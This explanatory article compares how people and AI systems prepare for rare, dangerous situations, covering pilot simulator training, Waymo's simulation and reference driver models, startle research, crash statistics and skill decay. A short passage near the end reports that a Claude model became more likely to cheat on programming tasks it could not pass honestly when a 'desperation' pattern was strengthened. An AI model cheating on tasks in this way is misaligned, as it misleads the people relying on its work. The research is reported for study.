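# How People and AI Systems Differ in Preparing for Rare Situations

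## What preparing for a rare situation involves

Pilots, doctors, drivers and a growing number of computer systems do work in which a rare event can kill people. Preparing for such an event means learning the right response before it happens. An airline pilot prepares for an engine failure in a flight simulator, where an instructor cuts one engine at the point in take-off when losing it is most dangerous. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, also uses a simulator to prepare its driving software. The simulator generates artificial camera images and laser-scanner readings, and engineers have used it to present the software with a car coming the wrong way, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a tornado (Waymo, 2026).

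Ordinary experience would teach neither of them enough. Sallee and Gibbons (1998), in *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response*, an industry study for the US aviation regulator, found that engines had become so reliable that many crews had little or no experience of a real failure. Yet the rate per departure of accidents in which a crew mishandled a harmless engine fault had stayed roughly the same for years. Since faults had become rarer, this suggests that crews facing one had become more likely to mishandle it. Rehearsing engine failures in real aircraft was also causing about two accidents a year, compared with about three a year from mishandled faults in commercial service, and the study group wanted the exercise moved into simulators.

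If some kind of driving event happens once in 10 million miles (an illustrative rate), Waymo's fleet would have met it about 20 times by February 2026, when its cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo equates 270 million miles with a little over 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes one lifetime about 900,000 miles. The expected number of encounters in a lifetime is then 0.09, and a driver's chance of meeting the event at least once is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9 per cent.

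Twenty encounters are still few for a machine to learn from. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2021) wrote that a vision algorithm needs tens of thousands of images before it can recognise a tiger. The fleet also misses most rarer events. An event that happens once in a billion miles on average has an 82 per cent chance of not occurring in 200 million miles. If a thousand different events are each that rare, however, the fleet encounters one of them every million miles on average. Over 200 million miles, that makes 200 encounters, about 180 of which involve an event the fleet has not met before.

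### Foreseen and unforeseen events

An engine failure is a *foreseen rare event* because it seldom happens, but trainers have it on a list and can rehearse it. Regulations require that an airliner be able to fly on safely after losing its most critical engine at the most critical point of the flight, so designers and trainers have both thought about it in advance. An *unforeseen event* is an event, or a combination of familiar events, that nobody put into the training. Cummings describes a 2017 collision in Las Vegas in which a lorry driver slowly backed up to make room for a manoeuvre and expected the vehicle behind to back up too. That vehicle was a driverless shuttle that could not reverse and had no rule for this case. Lorries and reversing are both common on roads, but the shuttle's designers had not provided for the negotiation between two drivers that the situation required.

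Whether an event counts as foreseen depends on the training. A tornado became a foreseen event for Waymo's software once an engineer put one into the simulator. Training can also cover one form of an event and omit another. In December 1994 a small turboprop airliner had a fatal crash at Raleigh-Durham. Investigators concluded that the pilot had wrongly assumed an engine failure, apparently after misreading a warning light, and then responded improperly. Sallee and Gibbons found that training programmes covered flying with one engine lost well, but neglected the sounds and vibrations of the malfunctions that crews were most likely to mishandle. No regulation required training in recognising them.

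Lists also go out of date. A long-standing critic of training standards, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, complained that pilots were spending their training time on the threats of the 1960s. Aviation responded by changing the purpose of its rehearsals. The *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, defined training that develops and assesses a pilot's overall capability across a range of core competencies, whereas older programmes measured performance in single events or manoeuvres. (ICAO replaced the manual with a new edition in 2026.) Pilots still rehearse particular failures, in the hope that the abilities they practise will carry over to a failure that nobody has listed.

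### Policies, training distributions and distribution shift

In machine learning, engineers prepare a driving system by training its *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the system senses into actions such as braking and steering. The policy starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. A training program presents a situation, compares the policy's action with a better one (such as what a careful driver did, or whatever avoids the collision in a simulation), and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the policy's next attempt closer to the better action. After many rounds, engineers usually stop adjusting the numbers and install the policy in the vehicle.

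The *training distribution* is the range of situations in those rounds, together with the frequency of each. The frequencies matter because training pushes down an average:

average error = Σ p(s) × e(s)

Here p(s) is the share of training that situation s takes up, and e(s) is the size of the policy's error in that situation. If a situation makes up one ten-millionth of the training, the policy can fail in it every time and barely change the average error, so training on ordinary driving alone does almost nothing to correct the failure. In a simulator, engineers can choose p(s). If they raise it to one in a hundred, the situation counts 100,000 times as much toward the average. Flight simulators likewise give pilots repeated practice with engine failures, which they almost never meet at work.

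*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training distribution. The situations themselves may be new, as when a policy trained in Phoenix first drives through snow, or only their proportions may change, as when cycling becomes more common in a city. Waymo's published safety record comes from pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) noted, so it is little evidence of how its cars would perform on a farm track. In the extreme case, an unforeseen event, p(s) is zero, so the average places no limit on the error, and the policy's behaviour depends entirely on what carries over from other situations. Engineers call it *brittleness* when a small or unfamiliar change causes a large, abrupt loss of performance.

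People also experience distribution shift. A crew that has rehearsed engine failure only as a clean loss of thrust will find it different when a real engine bangs and shakes. *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a training text for pilots, reports that many crews have felt unprepared to diagnose the malfunctions they encountered. It attributes this to the rarity of the malfunctions and the limits of simulating them.

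### Comparing people and machines since 1951

The systematic comparison of people with machines goes back to air traffic control. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, was planning research for a national control system and wanted general principles for dividing the work between people and machines. It produced 11 statements, now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them in full. They are paraphrased below.

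| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, with great and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
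| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Of the abilities that Fitts and his colleagues listed, improvisation, induction and judgement are the most relevant to rare situations, and the list credits all three to humans. They reasoned that an experienced controller can deal with a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar cases. They also suspected that people cope better than machines with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, when informed observers thought human operators would have put at least some calls through. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that this evidence was sketchy, and they limited the whole list to the machines of their time because nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

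De Winter and Dodou describe two main criticisms that later researchers made of the list. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because handing a task to a computer changes the person's job and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Others argued that once somebody can describe a task exactly, a machine can do it, so the human column may contain only tasks that nobody has described yet. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of which jobs get automated and why. Its more obvious defect as a guide to rare situations is that it treats "judgement" as something people simply have, regardless of how they acquired it or how unusual the situation is.

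Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, put a sliding scale in its place. She took three levels of behaviour from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and added a fourth:

- *Skills* are highly practised, nearly automatic actions, such as holding an aircraft's heading, altitude and speed. Computers generally do these better, provided that their sensors are reliable.
- *Rules* are stored procedures. A warning light comes on, and the pilot finds the right page of the manual and follows it. Choosing the right procedure takes some interpretation.
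- *Knowledge* means using a mental model to make a plan where no procedure settles the matter. In 2009 the captain of an airliner that had lost its engines over New York had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River, and chose the river.
- *Expertise* is the fast judgement of somebody who has used such knowledge under widely different conditions.

In this scheme, uncertainty rises from skills to expertise because of missing information, failing sensors or variables that nobody identified in advance. People's advantage over computers grows with that uncertainty. The advantage depends on expertise, however, and Cummings insists that hours alone do not make an expert. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less expert than one who has dealt with many system failures in the same time. Her example of human failure is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice corrupted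 its airspeed readings. She writes that the pilots could not cope with the uncertainty because they had not gained the appropriate knowledge or expertise. Even in the Hudson landing, computers did part of the work by trimming the aircraft and calculating the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to hold.

### Cummings's case against AI in safety-critical work

By 2021 Cummings had developed the scheme into an argument about machine learning in general. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from what the senses or sensors deliver, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and context to supply what is missing. Drivers use top-down reasoning to infer where a lane marking runs under snow, or to recognise a stop sign partly covered by leaves. On her account, machine learning reasons only bottom-up. It detects patterns that recur in its examples but has no understanding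 of causes, so it fails in situations the examples don't cover. Engineers respond to each failure by collecting more examples of it, which she compares to plugging a dyke with a finger, because the work starts again with every new sensor or set of conditions. Combining learned networks with hand-written rules would not solve the problem, she argues, because neither copes with great uncertainty. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

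The claim is strongest when it concerns only unforeseen events. More data and simulation would then increase the number of foreseen events but never give a machine the ability to handle unforeseen ones, and the machine could perform very well on average with none of that ability.

Part of the 2021 case is now out of date. Cummings rated driverless cars at level 6 on NASA's nine-step scale of technical maturity, the level of a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of the 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 841, which implies about 1,025 crashes for human drivers and 185 for its own cars. But that record is only weak evidence against the strong form of the claim.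 Over that distance, the cars would have met a once-in-10-million-miles event 27 times. Even if the software had crashed and injured somebody every time, those 27 crashes could all be among the 185, and the reduction would still be 82 per cent.

A proper test of Cummings's argument has to look at the rare cases themselves, and at systems newer than the late-2010s image recognisers that supplied much of her evidence. Waymo's simulator, for instance, can produce scenes the fleet has never recorded because it builds on a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Her argument leaves open whether such broad training amounts to the contextual knowledge she found missing. She has not softened her position, and in the slides of a later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she rules generative AI out of safety-critical systems entirely. The National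 Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is less absolute and calls for manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use.

### When a difference is a real disanalogy

A feature of how people or machines prepare for rare situations is a real difference between them only if the other side has no counterpart to it. Comparing a well-prepared person with a badly prepared machine, or the reverse, can easily make a difference in quality of preparation look like a difference between people and machines.

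The worry that driving systems learn from simulations that may be wrong is sound, and it applies to human pilots too. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman objected that with one AI talking to another, it is unclear where the ground truth is. Sallee and Gibbons found that many flight simulators reproduced engine faults inaccurately or without the telltale noise and vibration, which in some cases taught crews the wrong thing. Air France 447 similarly weakens the contrast between the rigid machine and the improvising human. At most, that contrast holds for people with the right preparation, and whether it holds even for them depends on what a broadly trained machine can do.

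Pooled experience works better, because the fleet's 20 encounters can all go into training one policy, while 20 human drivers have only one encounter each to learn from. Aviation also pools experience, and ICAO's programme bases its exercises on accident reports, incident reports and flight data from across the industry. But each pilot has to learn the lesson separately in the simulator, and some will learn it better than others. A software update puts the same numbers into every car, including any mistakes they contain.

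## Startle, surprise and speed of response

A prepared response helps only if it comes in time. When an engine bangs, the pilot's body startles before the pilot knows what has happened, and for some seconds this can interfere with the trained response. Driving software doesn't startle, but whether that makes it faster in practice depends on its own delays and on how quickly an attentive person can respond.

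*Startle* is the involuntary bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. *Surprise* is the reaction to something that contradicts a person's expectations. They often occur together, but *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes cases of each without the other. People still flinch at a loud noise when they have been warned about it, and a subtle autopilot fault can surprise a crew without startling them. Surprise can also occur when an expected event doesn't happen, whereas startle always needs a stimulus. A search of US incident reports written by pilots from 1994 to 2013 found 902 that involved surprise and 134 that involved startle.

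### From reflex to reframing

A startling stimulus takes two routes through the brain. On the fast route, signals reach the amygdala, which quickly assesses the threat, and then the brainstem, which starts a movement. Facial muscles begin to contract about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus. Within about 100 milliseconds, the person blinks, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows. The slower route runs through the cortex, which takes around 500 milliseconds to identify the stimulus, so the person moves before they can judge whether there is any danger.

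The reaction fades quickly after a false alarm, but if the threat is real, a stress response builds up. Adrenaline and cortisol enter the blood, heart rate and blood pressure rise, and attention narrows to whatever seems most threatening, which may not be what matters most. Diarra and colleagues give rough durations from earlier experiments: simple movements are disrupted for about 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10 seconds, and information processing is impaired for 30 to 60 seconds. A pilot may also immediately do the wrong thing. The review cites Colgan Air flight 3407, whose pilot pulled back on the controls when the aircraft approached a stall, although recovery requires pushing the nose down.

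The effects of surprise are slower than those of startle. People interpret what they see through a *frame*, a set of related knowledge and procedures that fits the situation they believe they are in. When the evidence stops fitting the frame, they have to replace it with a better one, which psychologists call *reframing*. This takes deliberate reasoning, which stress impairs. A pilot who is both startled and surprised therefore has to reframe when stress makes it harder, and may settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

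### Two experiments with pilots

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short solo flights in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Two flights were uneventful. In the others, an engine failed, a flap stuck on one side, cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, lightning struck, the main display went black, or a false stall alarm sounded. Meanwhile, a voice read out a digit every two and a half seconds, and the pilots clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Slower clicks than in a test on the runway indicated that flying left them less spare mental capacity. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

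Pilots' clicks were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, so they would be about a fifth of a second slower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. After the researchers adjusted for startle and surprise, clicks were still 257 milliseconds slower during an engine failure than during a normal take-off. Much of that delay probably came from controlling a lopsided aircraft by hand, although the design could not separate manual control from the other features of each flight. Surprise had no separate effect on click speed, and neither startle nor surprise measurably affected accuracy.

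Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less (a correlation of −0.60). Older pilots also slowed down less, to almost the same degree, so the result only suggests that practice helps. The pilots knew they were safe, and Chen and colleagues think their startle was probably milder than in a real emergency, so the fifth of a second is better read as a low estimate of the delay in one.

The apparent harmlessness of surprise is harder to accept because an earlier experiment found a large effect. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested how well 20 airline pilots, with about 7,000 flight hours on average, recovered from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilots were briefed on the recovery procedure and practised it in the simulator, then met the same stall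 under two conditions, in varying order. In one, the experimenters told them that the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun. Just as this stall started, an experimenter asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, which took their eyes off the instruments.

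| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The staged distraction partly explains the extra two seconds, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge. The errors in procedure are better evidence of the effect of surprise, since the pilots had practised that procedure minutes earlier. No pilot followed it better when surprised. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions, and the pilots' ratings of their own anxiety did not differ significantly, so extra stress probably does not explain much of the drop in performance. One pilot reported starting with a different mental image of the task and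 having to switch, which describes reframing fairly well. Still, every pilot recovered safely, and they lost on average only 186 feet more altitude in the surprise stall.

The two experiments are compatible if surprise affects the choice of action more than the speed of thought. Pilots can click for odd and even numbers without understanding what has gone wrong with the aircraft. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. A pilot whose engine fails on a test flight full of odd events has to revise their understanding of the situation only a little. The pilots in the stall experiment had to revise theirs much more, because they had been led to expect something else. This need to reframe is also why regulators want surprise in simulator training.

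### What slows a machine

A driving computer has no startle reflex or stress hormones, and it processes sensor data as thoroughly in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first. But it still needs time to respond. A camera or laser scanner takes readings at intervals. Software has to pick out an object, often compare several readings to estimate where it is going, and calculate a new path, and then the brakes take a moment to engage. Because the readings are noisy, a system that brakes at the first faint sign of an obstacle will also brake for shadows and plastic bags. Waiting for more evidence reduces these false alarms but delays the response, as it does for people.

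A short delay in braking adds many metres to a car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 14 metres to stop. If the driver takes 1.4 seconds to begin braking, the car covers 21 metres before it starts to slow, and stops after 35. If a machine took half a second (an illustrative figure), the car would stop after about 22.

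Some human drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so comparing a machine with drivers in general would mix its advantage in responding with its other advantages. To isolate the response, researchers need a *reference driver model*, a computer model of how an attentive, competent person would respond to a conflict on the road.

### How reference driver models work

Waymo's first such model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The main difficulty is deciding when to start timing the driver's response. In a laboratory, timing starts when a light comes on and ends when the subject presses a pedal. On a road, a car at a junction may creep forward, hesitate and then pull out, so the emergency has no obvious starting point. *Benchmarking AV Safety*, Waymo's account of the model, explains that a fixed laboratory reaction time makes people look too slow in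 sudden conflicts and too fast in gradual ones. NIEON therefore starts timing when the situation first departs from what the driver would have expected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the underlying idea that surprising evidence then accumulates until the driver responds.

Waymo uses the NIEON model as a pass mark for its driving software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario. The model has an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose between braking, swerving left and swerving right without knowing the outcome, because the testers simulate all three and count only the best result.

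A newer model, ReD (for Reference Driver), makes that choice itself. Waymo announced it in June 2026, and Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works. Schumann and several co-authors are at Delft University of Technology, the others at Waymo. The simulated driver follows a plan and repeatedly predicts what other vehicles may do next. At each step the program calculates how badly the current plan is likely to turn out, for instance because it now leads to a collision. That quantity, s, is the driver's surprise, and it accumulates in a running total, E. In outline:

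E(now) = E(a moment ago) + λ × s(now)

The constant λ sets how fast surprise builds up. While E stays below a threshold, the driver keeps extending the current plan. Once E reaches the threshold, the driver discards the plan and searches for a new one, so surprise serves as a sign that the plan no longer fits. The search covers a limited number of candidates because people under time pressure cannot consider many. If the new plan involves braking, the model adds 0.2 seconds for moving the foot between pedals.

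In one simulated run, the driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead brakes hard.

| Time since the car ahead braked | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | The simulated driver detects that it is braking |
| 1.2 s | Accumulated surprise reaches the threshold, and the driver chooses emergency braking |
| 1.4 s | The foot has changed pedals, and the car begins to slow |

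Only the last 0.2 seconds of the driver's delay comes from moving a foot. A machine also has to detect the braking and decide that its plan has failed, so its advantage over an attentive driver depends on how quickly it does both. The simulated driver responds sooner when the danger is more urgent, as people did in a pooled analysis of earlier braking experiments. At very short gaps, the simulated response still takes about a second, but the experiments did not cover gaps that short, so this part of the model is untested.

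The model also reproduces a human failure that has little to do with reflexes. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car drifted across the road towards the participants. Most steered around it when it crossed at a steep or slight angle, but most collided with it when it came at an intermediate angle, straight at them. ReD collided in 82 per cent of its runs of the intermediate version. It tended to predict that the other car would return to its lane, as cars normally do, and it could not find an escape route that worked for all the paths the car might take. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many candidate plans, the figure fell to 52 per cent. If the model represents people accurately, considering more options could help a machine more here than faster brakes would, though nearly two-thirds of the collisions would remain.

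ReD has no component for startle or stress. It models surprise only in the cognitive sense, and its driver never freezes or grips the wheel. Both models therefore describe people at their best, so they are demanding benchmarks for a machine but poor guides to how an ordinary driver would react to a lorry suddenly blocking the road.

### The reconstructed crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a study by Waymo staff, used NIEON to test the company's software on real fatal crashes. The researchers reconstructed crashes from a ten-year period around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with the software in place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's sudden action. In 16 cases, a conflict developed that called for evasive action. They then reran those cases with NIEON responding.

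Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and NIEON, the model of an attentive human driver, prevented 10. The system removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON. It also did better than NIEON on injury risk in all 16 cases, which is stronger evidence of an advantage than a difference of two collisions.

The study's set-up limits what can be concluded from this comparison. NIEON took over only after the conflict had begun, and it inherited the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen beforehand. The comparison therefore measures only the evasive response, not the careful driving that prevents conflicts. According to Waymo, such driving had already avoided more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes in the original set. The study excluded crashes in which the Waymo car would have been struck from behind. Waymo first released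 the results in 2022, before their formal publication, so they reflect the software of that time. Waymo also built both the system and the benchmark, and many small design choices, even if made honestly, could have favored its system.

### Attention without a response

Waymo's result does not hold for driving software in general. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) tested six recent driving models, none of them Waymo's. Four were built on models that process images and language, and two on models that generate video. The researchers took real driving scenes and inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car exactly where the vehicle's front bumper would be between half a second and two seconds later. They compared the path each model planned with and without the obstacle. Nothing else in the images changed, so any difference between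 the paths was a reaction to the obstacle.

The models reacted weakly. In four of them, having the pedestrian in view raised the share of safe plans by about two percentage points at most. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result for a pedestrian, with a standing figure two seconds ahead, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe. A person who first noticed a pedestrian half a second away would also hit them, but leaving out the cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the models' scores. A standard object detector found the obstacles in 99 per cent of the images, so they were not hard to see. Both Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, and they often described the pedestrian as a hazard but then planned a path into them.

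This resembles the case of the pilots who had just practised a stall recovery and did not use it, but the causes are probably different. The pilots had learned the response but were in the wrong frame to retrieve it, whereas the driving models had probably never learned it, because their training consisted mostly of uneventful journeys. The results of extra training support this explanation. After Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model on edited scenes that called for hard braking, it braked much better, even for objects that were not in the extra training and in unedited real scenes. Its ordinary driving got only slightly worse.

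### Crash rates on the road

Simulation results may not hold in real traffic. The table gives crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Driverless Waymo | Human drivers | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
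| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |

The last row comes from outside the company, from *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. Driverless firms have to report scrapes that human drivers never mention, so comparing all reported crashes would make driverless cars look worse than they are. After this filtering, their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

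Waymo instead deals with the same problem by raising the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent instead of 82. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which biases the injury figures slightly in Waymo's favour because those cars had no occupants to injure. Neither the correction nor the empty cars come close to explaining the difference between the human and Waymo injury rates.

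Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often, and that reduction could still be due to chance. Drivers typically rear-end someone because they fail to notice or respond in time, so constant monitoring should help most in preventing these crashes when the Waymo is the car behind. When it is the car in front, braking quickly doesn't stop an inattentive driver from hitting it.

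### Why deaths take so many miles to count

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without one, and that its true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate as high as r with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be 5 per cent or less, so rn must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The miles needed are therefore about 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The American rate in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million, or 250 million miles without a death, to show that its own rate is lower.

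The threshold depends on what one counts. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. On this measure, the threshold would be 136 million miles without a fatal crash. They found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars, but those cars had covered only about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

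Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, with one death on record. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was standing still and was not at fault, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include the death. That death raises the required distance from 250 million miles to about 395 million, and each further death raises it again. The fleet's software also changes over such distances, so even a sufficient total would combine miles driven by different versions, some of them no longer in use.

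Serious injuries are common enough that this problem mostly doesn't apply to them, and the evidence on them is already strong. Waymo's fleet had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had nearly 60.

### Common conflicts and strange ones

A low crash rate is mainly evidence about the conflicts that cause most crashes. In Waymo's breakdown, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Rear-end crashes, collisions with pedestrians and a few other common types make up nearly all the rest of the roughly 1,000 crashes expected of human drivers, with 20 listed under "all others". The categories are based on how the vehicles collided, not how unusual the circumstances were, so a crash at a junction during a power cut would count as a junction crash.

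Injury figures leave out many strange situations because nobody gets hurt. A car that stops in a blackout, for example, adds nothing to the injury count, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation of several hundred incidents in which Waymo cars drove into flooded streets and construction zones, got in the way of emergency crews, and stopped in large numbers when San Francisco lost power. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, which is true but also to be expected of rare events.

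Tests against reference drivers have a similar limit. Kusano and colleagues built their library from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's driving data and expert knowledge. They aimed to cover conflicts that the cars might reasonably meet, including rare ones such as a driver running a red light at high speed, and left sensor failures to other tests. The records suggest that Waymo's system responds quickly to a red-light runner, which is valuable. But recognising a red-light runner requires little reframing, and a few tenths of a second matter less when the difficulty is working out what is going on.

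### Do language models have anything like stress?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of people under pressure. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model playing a Pokémon game. When its creatures were close to defeat, the model's written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape. It played worse during these stretches and sometimes stopped using a route-finding tool that it had used before. The report describes this as simulated "panic", based on watching the game rather than on a controlled experiment. A more ordinary explanation is that a model that keeps writing about one problem fills its working text with that problem and so gives less weight to everything else.

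Experiments inside a model provide firmer evidence. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Anthropic reported finding patterns of activity inside a Claude model that corresponded to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. When they artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not pass honestly. Strengthening the calm pattern made cheating less likely. This showed that the patterns were a cause of the behaviour and did not just reflect it. The researchers did not claim that the model felt anything.

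The resemblance to human stress is partial. A language model does not flinch, and a "desperate" pattern does not slow its processors, so it does not lose seconds as a pilot does. But its judgement may worsen like a stressed person's, with attention fixed on the threat and a bad solution accepted too readily. In a pilot the effect wears off as the body calms down, whereas in a model it may last as long as the text that triggered it stays in the model's context. This evidence comes from a game and programming tasks, so it provides little information about driving software that has learned mainly from recorded journeys.

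## Skill decay in people and forgetting in machines

Years can pass between learning a response to an emergency and needing it. *Skill decay* is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, and it affects rare responses most because people don't practice them in their daily work. A trained neural network keeps its abilities as long as nobody alters it, but engineers often alter networks, and a change that adds one ability can damage another.

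### How fast people lose a skill

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) has the largest set of measurements, combining 1,344 results from 457 reports. The participants had learned a skill involving movement, such as CPR, suturing, shooting or flying, and took a test after a period of little or no use. They had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, 13 months when it measured speed, and 11 months when it measured a mixture of the two.

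Suppose that a nurse learns a procedure and then doesn't use it for 12 months. The half-loss time is only one point on a curve, so what the nurse still has at 12 months depends on the curve's shape. In straight-line loss, the same amount disappears every month. In exponential loss, the same fraction of whatever is left disappears every month. If H is the half-loss time and t is the time without practice, both in months, then:

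straight line: share of the gain kept = 1 − t ÷ 2H (until nothing is left)

exponential: share of the gain kept = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

| What the test scores | Half-loss time | Kept at 12 months, straight line | Kept at 12 months, exponential | Kept at 24 months, straight line | Kept at 24 months, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.5 months | 8% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Speed | 13 months | 54% | 53% | 8% | 28% |
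| Mixture | 11 months | 45% | 47% | 0% | 22% |

At 12 months, the straight line and the exponential give similar estimates for speed, because 12 months is close to the half-loss time, where the two curves cross. Their estimates for accuracy differ greatly, so a hospital that believed the straight line would retrain the nurse almost from the beginning, while one that believed the exponential might give only a refresher.

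The study's own estimate lies between the two. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the article, puts the share of accuracy kept at 12 months at 20 per cent. That figure also comes from a straight line, but this line starts with about a sixth of the gain already missing, and the rest disappears at a steady 0.08 standard deviations a month. Curves fitted the accuracy results better, but they implied that people improve again at some point without practising, so Tatel kept the line.

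There are too few long studies to settle how skill loss progresses over time. Of the 493 intervals in Tatel's main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Some evidence on CPR suggests that the loss levels off. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a comparison of 205 medical students, who retained an average of 90 per cent of their training after one month, 74 per cent after 18 months, 62 per cent after 30 and 61 per cent after 42. The comparison was cross-sectional, so it did not follow the same students over time, but a steady decline towards zero would fit those figures badly.

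Time alone is a poor predictor of skill loss, accounting for only about 14 per cent of the real differences between the accuracy results. Accuracy fell by 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks, compared with roughly 0.05 on real-world tasks. People tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. Occasionally using a skill during the gap slowed the loss of accuracy.

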